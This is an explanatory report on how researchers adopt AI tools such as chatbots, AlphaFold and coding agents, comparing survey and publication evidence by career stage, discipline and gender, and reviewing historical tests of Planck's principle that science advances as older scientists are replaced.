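# AI tools in research: who adopts them, who holds back, and what happens to research skills

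## Adopting an AI tool in research: the basic distinctions

Researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to search the literature, predict the shapes of molecules, write analysis code and edit papers. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, traces the spread of machine learning into the sciences to the 1990s, when each system did one narrow job, such as classifying or predicting. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave any researcher with a web browser access to a general-purpose system. Uptake since then has been uneven, and people usually explain this in one of two ways. Some say that older researchers resist new tools, and that science must wait for younger people to replace them. Others say that experienced researchers hold back because they expect to lose skills that still matter. Testing either explanation requires first defining what counts as using a tool and what counts as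 holding back.

### Three kinds of tool in one project

In an invented project, a microbiologist and a doctoral student want to know why one strain of bacteria survives an antibiotic that kills related strains. They read what others have found, choose one explanation to test, design an experiment, run it, analyse the measurements, write a paper and respond to the referees' comments.

The pair can use a chatbot for the reading. A chatbot is a program that answers typed requests on almost any subject, in a back-and-forth conversation. It can summarise papers and list the known ways bacteria resist antibiotics. The pair still has to decide which explanation is worth a year of work.

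Suppose the student suspects that an enzyme breaks the drug down. To design the experiment, they need the enzyme's shape, but traditional methods of finding it, such as X-ray crystallography, are laborious. AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The student can use the prediction to see which parts of the enzyme line the pocket where the drug would sit, and choose which to alter. AlphaFold is a specialised model that does this job very well but can't help revise a clumsy paragraph.

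Once the bacteria have grown and the measurements are in, the student can turn to a coding agent, an AI system that independently writes, runs and corrects analysis code to reach a stated goal. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known examples. The student supplies a folder of data and a sentence describing what to estimate. The agent writes a script, runs it, hits an error because someone labelled two plates differently, changes the labels and produces a figure. It may have changed the labels incorrectly, so it is the student's job to check. Checking whether an AI output is correct before relying on it is called verification.

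The pair uses the chatbot again for the writing, where it can tidy the English and look for flaws in the argument before a referee reads the paper.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. They found that scientists use general language models for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data, with little overlap between the two. Among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), generating code was by far the most common use of AI, followed by editing. 97% of those who used coding agents had AI generate code, as did 77% of the other AI users. Only a third of all the AI users had ever let AI draft prose, although much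 of the public argument is about machine-written papers.

The tools are getting harder to tell apart. Jedlička treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum of autonomy, since some chatbots now carry out long searches on their own. Agents can also use specialised resources. For example, Google announced in *Gemini for Science* a bundle that connects agents to the AlphaFold Database and more than 30 other life-science databases and tools. In the invented project, the student could also ask the agent to fetch the enzyme's structure.

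By late 2026 such systems can go well beyond helping with single steps to prove theorems and discover algorithms. Teams of cooperating agents, such as Google's Co-Scientist, review literature, generate hypotheses, design experiments and criticise one another's proposals. In the most automated settings, Jedlička writes, the human role can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Some laboratories also connect AI to robots that carry out physical experiments. Testing whether the results are true is still slow. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking outputs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the clearest breakthroughs so far cluster in fields that already had good data infrastructure, such as structural biology. What the tools can offer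 therefore depends a good deal on the researcher's field.

### Trying, adopting and delegating

"Do you use AI?" is a poor survey question because someone who once asked a chatbot for a synonym could honestly answer yes or no. That person has tried a tool, but adoption here means regular use of a tool in one's own research. Delegation means handing a whole task to a tool and checking the result, rather than using it for help along the way.

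A survey by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a professional society for policy researchers, shows how much hangs on the wording. According to APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026), 322 people responded in April and May 2026, after invitations through social media, a newsletter and e-mail. The tallies in APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results* support almost any headline:

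| What counts as use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose assistant, in the past 12 months | 84% |
| Any AI tool, at least once a week | 65% |
| Any AI tool, daily or almost daily | 33% |
| AI coding tools or coding agents, in the past 12 months | 29% |
| Specialised research AI tools, in the past 12 months | 19% |

In this table, the gap between 84% and 33% mostly reflects a stricter frequency threshold, while the gap between 84% and 29% reflects a different tool over the same period. The 65% figure is also slightly uncertain. APPAM's frequency question had no "never" option, so the 12% who had used no AI tools either skipped it or picked the lowest category. If they all skipped it, the weekly share of the whole sample is closer to 57%.

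In Anthropic's survey of 1,260 respondents in February and March 2026, 81% said they had used generative AI in their research, and 20% said they used a coding agent more than once a week. The first question covered any generative AI at any time, while the second covered one kind of tool at a set frequency, so the gap doesn't show that three in four of those who tried AI stopped short of adopting it. A sociologist who consults a chatbot every morning but doesn't use a coding agent counts in the 81% and not in the 20%. The sample also leans toward people curious about AI, since Anthropic, which sells one of the agents in question, recruited respondents for a study that offered access to its product.

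Researchers who try an AI tool don't always keep using it. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023), in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, followed scientists through their publications from 1980 to 2020 and found that only about half of those who tried AI went on using it. Scientists in that period often had to build their own machine learning tools, so the figure is no guide to whether researchers today keep using chatbots.

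Estimates of AI adoption based on publications are much lower than those based on surveys. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, searched papers for foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They estimate that 1.5% of papers in 2024 used or customised one. Counting every paper that cites such a model would have overstated adoption by 160% over the preceding five years. The low figure is consistent with the surveys because a methods section describes what a reader needs to repeat the study, which doesn't include using a chatbot to fix the grammar.

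None of these numbers measures delegation. A researcher who uses a coding agent every day for small repairs and reads each line it writes delegates less than a colleague who hands over two complete analyses a year. Some researchers expect delegation to become the normal way of working. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva predicts that scientists will start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight, though she grants that agents "aren't fully reliable yet". If AI tools affect skills, how much work a person hands over probably matters more than how often they use the tools.

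### Reservations, constraints and lack of need

Researchers may not use a tool because they have reservations about it, because a constraint prevents them, or because they don't need it. A reservation is a reason a researcher gives for not using a tool, or for using it only on some tasks. For example, an economist may worry about missing a subtle error in code they didn't write. A constraint is an obstacle that would stop even a researcher who is keen to use the tool, such as a lack of access, permission or training. An epidemiologist faces a constraint if their patient records are on a locked server with no approved agent. A theorist who has no data to analyse may not need a coding agent.

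One way to sort the cases is to imagine offering each person free access, official permission and a week of training. Someone who was only constrained would start using the tool. Someone with a reservation would still decline and could explain why. The theorist would not know what to use it for.

Surveys tend to blur these categories. When APPAM asked what had kept people from adopting AI or expanding their use of it, 80% ticked "Concerns about accuracy, reliability, or usefulness", an option that combines doubts about quality with a possible lack of need. Data privacy, security or compliance, ticked by 61%, covers both personal worries and binding rules. Lack of training (27%) and cost (24%) are clearer constraints. The list had no option for people who didn't need the tools. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) runs into this problem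 with the low figure for coding tools, which it suggests may reflect a lack of know-how, training or a system that can handle restricted data. APPAM's results give the last explanation some support, since 45% of respondents often or always work with restricted or regulated data and only 28% said their organisation provides a secure computing environment.

Surveys that offer different answer options can get different results. In June 2024, researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies gave their top two reasons for limited AI use. The most common were legal uncertainty (17.6%), lack of knowledge (17.4%) and a shortage of suitable tools (16.6%), according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025). These are mostly constraints, many of which an employer could remove.

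Scientists' reasons for not using AI can also depend on whether they have tried it. Bianchini and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the journal *Nature* in which scientists who had experimented with AI blamed a lack of skills (80%) and of training resources (70%) for not using it more. Those with no experience of AI mostly said it wasn't useful for their research. Their answer alone doesn't show whether they had judged this accurately or had never looked into what AI could do.

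### What makes a new tool spread

Research on how people adopt new things began long before AI, and two of its frameworks recur in work on AI tools. The sociologist Everett Rogers described five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads. All five describe how potential users perceive the innovation, which may differ from how it actually is.

Relative advantage is the degree to which an innovation seems better than what it would replace. A coding agent offers a large advantage to someone who writes code slowly, and a smaller one to a professor whose students already do the programming. Compatibility is how well the innovation fits a person's values, experience and needs. An agent is a poor fit for researchers who believe analysts should understand every line of code behind their results. Complexity is how hard the innovation seems to understand and use, and it slows adoption. Many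 coding agents run in a command line, a text-only window that some researchers have never opened. Trialability is how easily people can experiment with the innovation on a small scale. Agents are easy to try because a researcher can point one at the data from an old paper and see whether it reproduces the published result. Observability is how visible the innovation's results are to others. A finished paper looks much the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so colleagues may learn about an agent only by talking to someone who uses one.

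Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...*, used Rogers's attributes to interpret the growth of AI-assisted writing in more than two million biomedical papers. It grew less among senior corresponding authors than among junior ones. Established authors may gain less from help with writing (low relative advantage), or they may be attached to their routines (low compatibility). Only the second explanation resembles resistance, and Liu and colleagues say they measured neither.

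Rogers warned against assuming that everyone should adopt an innovation, or that late adopters are irrational. Mechanical tomato pickers, for example, suited California's large farms but cost too much for small growers, who had good reason not to buy them.

The other framework, the technology acceptance model, is simpler. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) proposed that two beliefs predict whether people use a computer system: that it would improve their work, and that it would take little effort to use. In two studies covering 152 users and four programs in total, usefulness was the stronger predictor. Its correlation with use was 0.63 in one study and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for ease of use. In the first study, usefulness on its own accounted for about 40% of the variation in use and ease of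 use for about 20% (the squares of the correlations). Davis also found signs that ease of use works partly by making people judge a system more useful. But the studies relied on users' own reports of their current use or predictions of their future use, and people who like a program may overstate both.

Applying the model to a coding agent requires some care about what "easy" means. A researcher can request an analysis in one sentence, but verifying it may take an afternoon and may require the expertise that the agent seemed to make unnecessary. Two researchers could agree that an agent is easy to operate and still disagree about its usefulness, because only one of them counts the time spent verifying its work. The model also describes beliefs, so it does little to explain the epidemiologist with the locked server.

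### Three claims about seniority, generations and skill

Discussions of who adopts AI often confuse age, career age and cohort. Career age is the number of years since a researcher's first publication or doctorate; Liu and colleagues, for instance, classify authors with fewer than 15 years of publishing as junior. A cohort is the group of researchers who entered the profession in the same period. Someone who finishes a doctorate at 45 has a career age of zero and belongs to the newest cohort. In any single survey, everyone who started in 2006 has the same career age, so a gap between junior and senior researchers could reflect either their career stage or the period in which they trained.

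That ambiguity affects all three claims at issue. The first is that senior researchers hold back from AI tools. The second is that change comes through new generations. This is similar to Planck's principle, which holds that new scientific ideas prevail because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. The third is that the tools erode skills, either because experts stop practising or because trainees never learn them. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, though people often assert all three together. Senior researchers might hold back for a year and then change their habits, so the tools could spread without a generational change. And the people who lose the most skill could be those who adopted the tools early and willingly.

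## Planck's principle and its historical tests

The best-known argument that a profession changes by replacing its members comes from Max Planck, the German physicist who introduced the quantum in 1900. In his *Scientific Autobiography*, Planck wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but wins because they die and younger people grow up used to it. He also made the point in biblical terms: "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul." People now usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time".

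Planck was thinking of the cool reception of his own early work on thermodynamics, which isn't a very good example of his principle. The sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) that physicists accepted the work within little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposing camp, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did much to persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

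Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, quoted Planck's remark in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that scientists mostly do "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared framework called a paradigm, and that occasionally a new paradigm displaces the old one. He argued that supporters of the two paradigms judge evidence by partly different standards, so argument alone can't force anyone to switch, and he used Planck's remark to show that some scientists never do. But Kuhn also thought that most scientists eventually switch, so he supports Planck less than people often assume.

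Planck's principle combines several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- **Older scientists accept new ideas later.** Testing this requires the ages of a group of scientists and the dates when they accepted an idea.
- **Opponents seldom change their minds.** Here the test is to follow people who rejected an idea and see how many later accepted it.
- **Eminent scientists deter rivals while they are alive.** If so, other people should move into a field after its leading figure dies.
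- **Newcomers supply the new ideas.** This requires knowing who wrote the papers that changed a field, and whether they were new to the field or new to science altogether.

A field could convert nearly all its members in five years and still contain a famous professor whom nobody dares to challenge.

### Evolution, economic history and moving continents

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond ran an early statistical test in *Planck's Principle* (1978). They studied British scientists who were alive when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and compared each person's age that year with when they accepted evolution. Most scientists of every age had accepted it by 1869. Among those who had, age made no difference to how quickly they did so, but the minority who still held out were almost ten years older on average.

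Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker returned to the question in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). In *Max Planck on innovation and age*, Fischer cites their work as finding that age had no influence on the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869. With only 78 scientists, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant, so a modest effect of age could easily go unnoticed.

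Diamond also examined a more recent case, cliometrics, which is the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. It divided economic historians from the late 1950s on. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), Diamond classified 117 people as cliometricians or not and compared the result with their birth years. Younger people were significantly more likely, in the statistical sense, to be cliometricians, but birth year explained less than 10% of the variation, so age was a weak predictor of which side someone was on.

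Diamond also tried to test the principle with a list of economists who had accepted marginal utility theory, which explains prices by the value people put on one more unit of a good. These economists were between 4 and 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871. Because the list included no older economists and nobody who had rejected the theory, Diamond considered the test of questionable value.

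Messeri's own study concerned plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large plates that slowly move. He read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists working on relevant problems in the 1960s and early 1970s, and recorded the year each began to assume in their research that the crust moves. Those who had switched by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. In 1964 the gap was 23 years. It narrowed only after 1966, when strong new evidence arrived, and then reversed.

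Messeri explained this by professional risk. While most colleagues think a theory is absurd, supporting it can damage a career, and a senior scientist can withstand that better than someone without a permanent job. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists, who are less committed to the old view, accept it faster. The reception of Lavoisier's oxygen theory followed a similar course. The first converts were middle-aged men close to Lavoisier, and the young became more likely to accept the theory only after 1785. Messeri's sample included few very early adopters, so the exact gaps are less reliable than the reversal.

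Plate tectonics also counts against the claim that opponents seldom change their minds. Trefil, a physicist, writes that earth scientists gave up the idea of a fixed crust in less than five years once the data came in. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* says the theory went from fringe to total acceptance in ten years, "with nary a funeral in sight". Neither period is long enough for one generation to replace another. Earth scientists had rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s, but their long resistance was partly reasonable, since the theory had no good account of what moved the continents and some of its predictions were false.

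These tests show that scientists can change their minds in large numbers when the evidence is strong. But they covered only theories and methods that were eventually accepted, so they can't show how often powerful people prevent a good idea from being accepted. An idea that senior scientists had suppressed completely would have no date of acceptance to study.

### What happens to a field when its star dies

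Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to research fields after leading scientists died. They accepted that earlier tests gave Planck's principle little support, but suspected that normal science might be different. A revolutionary theory with overwhelming evidence is hard to ignore. Everyday research often produces no decisive result, so a leading scientist's preferences may count for more.

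They started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the relevant workforce, whom they selected for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about 40% died suddenly.

Azoulay and colleagues then defined the fields these stars had worked in. They took every paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. For each paper, they used an algorithm from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, to find articles on similar topics based on titles, abstracts and keywords. They treated each set of related articles as one small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields. The algorithm doesn't use data on citations or collaborations, so its results aren't biased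 towards the star's friends.

A topic may gain or lose popularity for reasons unrelated to a star's death, so the study compared the dead stars' subfields with 31,142 control subfields around papers by stars who were still alive. Each control paper was matched to a dead star's paper from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars' ages differed by at most five years. The estimated effect is the change in the dead stars' subfields minus the change in the control subfields over the same period (difference-in-differences). Before the deaths, the two groups had followed similar paths.

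| Papers in the subfield, excluding the star's own | Change after the death, relative to controls |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By people who had never worked with the star | +8.6% |
| By such outsiders, among the most-cited 1% of papers | about +38% |
| By everyone | +5.2%, not statistically significant at the usual 5% level |

Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the steep decline in their output didn't lower the total. Both changes grew over the following years, and grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern.

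Most of the outsiders hadn't published in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on its central questions, but they cited more recent work, drew on ideas from outside it and relied less on the star's papers. They didn't overturn the field's accepted views, and they didn't publish more overall, because they wrote these papers partly in place of papers on other topics.

Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to take on a famous rival than because stars had blocked their grants and papers. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. After the deaths of stars with above-median citations, outsiders' papers rose by about 13%. For the less-cited stars, the rise was about 4% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

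A star's circle may also keep outsiders away after the star dies. Outsiders entered less where researchers in the subfield formed a tight group, or where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels. These are only correlations, and many of the differences are too uncertain to be firm results.

This is good evidence that eminent scientists deter rivals, at least in the life sciences. It also supports the claim that newcomers supply new ideas, if "newcomer" means someone new to the subfield. The outsiders were "not necessarily novice scientists", and people publishing their first paper accounted for only 1.24% of the articles. Many of the outsiders were established researchers who changed topic. This counts as conversion in the sense that people already in the profession changed what they do, although another scientist's death prompted the change.

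The study isn't evidence that individuals refuse to change their minds, because nobody measured what the stars believed. If a biochemist welcomed new approaches but had a reputation that scared off anyone who might propose them, outsiders would publish more papers after the biochemist's death, just as they would if the biochemist had resisted new approaches. The decline among co-authors doesn't show stubbornness either, since they had lost a collaborator and perhaps a source of money and ideas.

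Stars who died younger account for most of the effect, while the effect for those who died at an advanced age was small and imprecisely estimated, so the study doesn't show that old age is the problem either. MIT News' *New science blooms after star researchers die, study finds* quotes Azoulay as saying that successful scientists may "overstay their welcome", but their eminence seems to matter more here than their age.

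### Ageing authors and ageing ideas

Other researchers have looked for age effects in the text and references of millions of papers. Packalen and Bhattacharya, in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, studied nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. According to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015), their program collected phrases of one to three words from titles and abstracts and checked when each had first appeared. An article that mentioned the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, would count as trying out a new idea in 1987 but not in 2007.

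Scientists were significantly more likely to use new ideas in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers. That fits Planck's picture, but the teams most likely to use new ideas paired a young first author with a more experienced last author. In biomedicine the last author usually runs the laboratory, so the older members of these teams probably helped, or at least did not hinder them. The measure also does not capture what researchers believe. A senior researcher may use few new phrases because they are still working on a problem they chose twenty years ago.

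Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and the University of Chicago sociologist James Evans made a broader claim in *Science* in 2026. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes their sample as 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. The average age of a scientist's references rose by about one month per year of career, or two and a half years over three decades. Older scientists were better at linking previously unconnected work, which the team calls novelty, but their papers scored lower on disruption, the replacement of old ideas by new ones.

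The disruption score depends entirely on citations. Take some paper, and let *A* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *C* the number that cite only its references. Then

$$D = \frac{A - B}{A + B + C}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is based on the idea that when a paper makes earlier work obsolete, people cite the paper and stop citing the earlier work.

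Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that people choose references for many other reasons. A paper with only three later citations, two of the first kind and one of the second, scores 0.33, though nobody would call it revolutionary. When they added the missing country names to one of the team's graphs, Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with more than 56% of their papers counting as disruptive on average. China had 26.9%, though its authors had almost the same average career age. This suggests that the index is picking up something other than scientific breakthroughs, such as a habit of citing local work. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also calls for reconsidering the index as a measure of paradigm-shifting work.

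This is a serious problem for the claim that disruption falls with age, though not for the simpler finding about older references. It also weakens the evidence from *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025), which found in 28 million papers that teams with a larger share of first-time authors scored as more disruptive. The correlation was 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores. However, the study found a similar pattern with a second measure, based on unusual combinations of references.

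Even if one accepts the index, the decline varies between scientists. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* paper, measured how quickly scientists move into new fields as they publish. It fitted the relation *F* ∼ *N*^β, where *F* is the number of fields a person has entered and *N* is the number of papers they have written. The polymath Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so doubling his papers multiplied the number of fields he had entered by about 1.65. For one specialist physicist, with a β of 0.23, the figure was about 1.17.

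Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, disruption scores declined with age in every group. But the quarter who moved most between fields scored about as high late in their careers as the most specialised quarter did early on. This comparison calls for some caution because β, the measure of movement between fields, covers the whole career. Someone who keeps entering new fields at 65 gets a higher β, so it couldn't have been used at 35 to predict who would stay inventive.

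After 1994, American universities could no longer make professors retire at a fixed age. Cui and colleagues concluded that this caused American scientists to cite older work than British ones, but an analysis by Larrègue and Gingras leaves little support for that claim. The difference between the countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and amounted to about 0.3 years. When Larrègue and Gingras extended the comparison, they found that references had been getting older in both countries since well before 1994, with no visible change in the trend afterwards. In the Web of Science, a large citation database, references averaged 10 years old in the United States and 9.9 in Britain between 1995 and 2024.

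Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". This is a much stronger claim than saying they prefer older references. People can cite the papers they learned from and still accept a new theory, as the geologists did.

### Is the principle a myth?

The philosopher of science K. Brad Wray thinks so, and Fischer quotes him saying exactly that. Wray points to evolution and similar episodes, where age had little or no influence on whether scientists accepted the new theory. He also found, in a 2003 article, that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of significant discoveries. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites this result, along with other studies that still found young scientists more creative.

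Some of that disagreement comes from the word "middle-aged". The scientific revolutionaries Fischer mentions had an average age of 38. Fischer defends calling this middle-aged because a European man's life expectancy in 1900 was 40.5 years, but infant deaths lowered that figure, and a man who had survived to become a scientist could expect to live much longer. A 38-year-old scientist today is often about ten years past the doctorate, still within the period when Packalen and Bhattacharya found the most use of new ideas. Planck himself was 42 when he introduced the quantum, and he later became an early supporter of Einstein, who was then unknown.

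Wray is right to reject Planck's psychological claim. In the best-documented cases, most opponents changed their minds, and age was a poor predictor of who would do so first. The best reply is that Planck's principle may still hold for fields as a whole. A few eminent scientists can shape what everyone else works on, whether or not they are stubborn, and averages over 78 or 117 individuals would not reveal this influence. Azoulay and colleagues found this sort of influence in the life sciences. But this defense abandons much of the principle, including the idea that the young must replace the old before anything can change.

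### Accepting a theory and taking up a tool

Accepting a theory means believing that it is true, or near enough to build on, while adopting a tool means changing how one works. A geologist in 1968 couldn't consistently believe both that continents move and that they stay put, but a biologist can predict one protein's shape with AlphaFold and determine the next by crystallography. A researcher can also believe that a coding agent works very well and never use it.

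Adopting a tool also differs from accepting a theory because whether the tool is worth using depends on a person's tasks, as with Rogers's tomato pickers. Someone who hasn't adopted it isn't necessarily mistaken. Measurements of the ocean floor, by contrast, gave every geologist the same reason to accept plate tectonics, and those who went on rejecting it were wrong.

Age could matter more or less for adopting tools than for accepting theories, and only data on AI use by age can settle which. Diamond notes that economic theories of learning seem to predict slower change among older people, who have fewer working years left to benefit from a new skill. This is a plausible reason for a 63-year-old not to spend two years learning to program, but not for avoiding a chatbot, which takes minutes to learn.

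Cliometrics is the historical case most like the adoption of a tool, because Diamond recorded what people practised. *The Integration of Economic History into Economics* (Margo, 2017) searched journals for statistical vocabulary to trace how cliometrics spread. Economic historians took up these methods more slowly than labour economists did, although some of their own leaders had championed them. Margo's explanation is that junior scholars need senior scholars' approval to get tenure, so they do the kind of work that senior scholars value. The founders of cliometrics, Robert Fogel and Douglass North, wanted economic history to remain distinct from the rest of economics. Fogel expected economic historians to write books and visit archives, as historians do.

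That first generation's influence faded after 2000, and people who finished their doctorates from then on published much more in mainstream economics journals. Margo offers the link between the two as an explanation that fits the timing, not as a test. Economics departments had also begun to select students for mathematical ability, so the newcomers might have worked differently even if Fogel and North had kept their influence.

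## Who uses AI in research, by age and career stage

Senior researchers use AI less than junior ones in almost every data set that compares them, but the size of the gap depends on the tool. The gap is modest for chatbots and for AI use in general. It is proportionally wider for coding agents, although it may disappear among researchers who still write their own code. For AI-assisted writing, the gap depends on which of a paper's authors is examined and whether that author works in an English-speaking country.

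Nearly all of these data record rank or years of experience rather than age. They also come from single surveys or short periods, so they can't separate the effects of career stage from those of cohort.

### Chatbots and general AI use

The publisher Springer Nature surveyed researchers in 117 countries or economies in March 2026 and received 10,480 usable responses. About 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience frequently used AI to gather information and to improve or edit papers, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more (*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, 2026). General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools respondents mentioned, so these figures largely reflect chatbot use.

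In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 people who had published in the field's leading journals and conferences. In mid-2025, 86% of early-career respondents used generative AI for research, compared with 79% in mid-career and 66% at an advanced stage. Only 62 people were in the most senior group, so the true gap between early-career and advanced researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percentage points. A lack of technical ability is unlikely to explain the gap, because software engineering researchers should find the technology easy to understand at any age.

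AI use varied about as much by region as by career stage. In the same survey, 93% of respondents from Asia used generative AI for research, compared with 73% of those from Europe. This difference could distort worldwide comparisons of junior and senior researchers. If a larger share of junior than senior respondents come from countries where AI use is high, some of the apparent career gap is a gap between countries.

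The link between experience and AI use can be very weak. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) collected responses from 868 scientists, nearly all at American universities, in July and August 2025. Students used generative AI for programming more often than people in any other position. But the correlation between years of programming experience and frequency of use was only −0.12, so experience accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation.

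*Who uses AI in research, and for what?* (Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an earlier survey, conducted in June 2024 at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies. The societies invited all their employees to take part, and 6,215 researchers gave complete answers. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 25.9% of them used AI tools at least daily and 22.2% never used them for work. Younger researchers tended to use the tools more often, but researchers with more advanced education were more familiar with AI, which suggests that familiarity doesn't simply decline as people move up the profession.

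The German survey questions covered AI tools of every kind, so the answers don't show whether respondents used a chatbot or a specialised model. The age pattern could be quite different for models such as AlphaFold, since a structural biologist may need one at any age.

### Coding agents

The best evidence on agents comes from Anthropic's survey of quantitative social scientists in early 2026. About 40% of the respondents were full or associate professors, 25% were assistant professors and 30% were doctoral students. Overall, 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, and the share among tenured professors was less than half of that.

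Junior researchers were also more likely to have used generative AI at all, but Anthropic found that the groups differed much more in their use of agents. Both findings come from the same people answering the same questionnaire, which makes them easier to compare than results from separate surveys, where differences could come from who answered.

Because Anthropic attracted respondents by offering access to its own agent, the 20% figure is more likely to be too high than too low for social scientists as a whole. The bias could shift the career gap in either direction. A professor who already pays for an agent from a grant has little reason to sign up for a free one, which would make senior use look too low. But busy professors may have replied only if they were unusually keen, which would make it look too high. However, the respondents resembled an earlier sample that received a more generic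 invitation.

The question's wording may also have affected the results. It covered agents that run in a command line, so researchers who used an agent only through a desktop application counted as non-users. If senior researchers are less comfortable with a command line, the survey would have missed more of the agent users among them.

In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (2026), Charles Yang of Renaissance Philanthropy looked for traces of actual use and found a different pattern. When Claude Code changes a program, the record of the change lists it as a co-author by default. Many scientists keep their programs on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and some link their GitHub profile to ORCID, a register that gives each researcher a unique number. Yang used these links to identify 15,933 scientists with active GitHub accounts and recent peer-reviewed publications. By February 2026, 331 of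 them (2.1%) had publicly recorded changes made with Claude Code.

Scientists near the start of their careers and senior scientists both used Claude Code at higher rates than scientists who had first published 3 to 10 years earlier.

Yang's total is much lower because Yang could count only public work with one agent, by people who had linked two online profiles and left the co-author setting on. Anthropic asked volunteers, who could also report private work.

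The two career patterns are harder to reconcile, but the most likely reason is that the studies included different senior researchers. A sociology professor who last wrote a script in 2009 counts as a non-user in the survey, but probably has no active GitHub account and so would not appear in Yang's data. The senior scientists in that data still program. Both results could then be correct, with senior researchers as a group using agents less and those who still write code using them at least as much as their mid-career colleagues.

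The answers O'Brien and colleagues collected offer some support for this. Among scientists who programmed with AI, those who mainly used a tool built for developers had a median of 9 years' programming experience, compared with 6 for those who mainly used a general chatbot. Programming experience was associated with slightly less AI use overall, but with more use of specialised coding tools. This is only indirect evidence about agents, because the developer tool was usually GitHub Copilot, which many people used to complete lines of code as they typed. Nine years' experience also doesn't necessarily indicate seniority, since a postdoc who started programming as an undergraduate could have that much.

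The U-shape needs more data, because a modest mid-career dip isn't a very secure finding with only 331 users in total. At a rate of about 2%, a group of 3,000 scientists would contain only 60 users, and chance alone could easily move the group's rate by half a percentage point in either direction.

### Discipline and gender

Among the social scientists, discipline made a bigger difference than career stage. Anthropic found that 39% of economists used agents, compared with 25% of political scientists, 6% of public health and communication researchers, and 4% of education researchers. Yang also found the highest rates among economists and other social scientists, at up to 3.4%, and the lowest in mathematics and environmental science, at about 1.4%. This range is much narrower, perhaps because everyone in the GitHub data already worked with code.

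The gender gap in agent use was about as large as the gap between junior and tenured researchers. Anthropic inferred gender from first names and found that people with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of people with typically female names. The gap remained between men and women in the same discipline and at the same career stage. In many fields, men hold a larger share of senior posts than of junior ones. Because men are more likely to use agents, a simple comparison of ranks in those fields may understate how much agent use falls with seniority.

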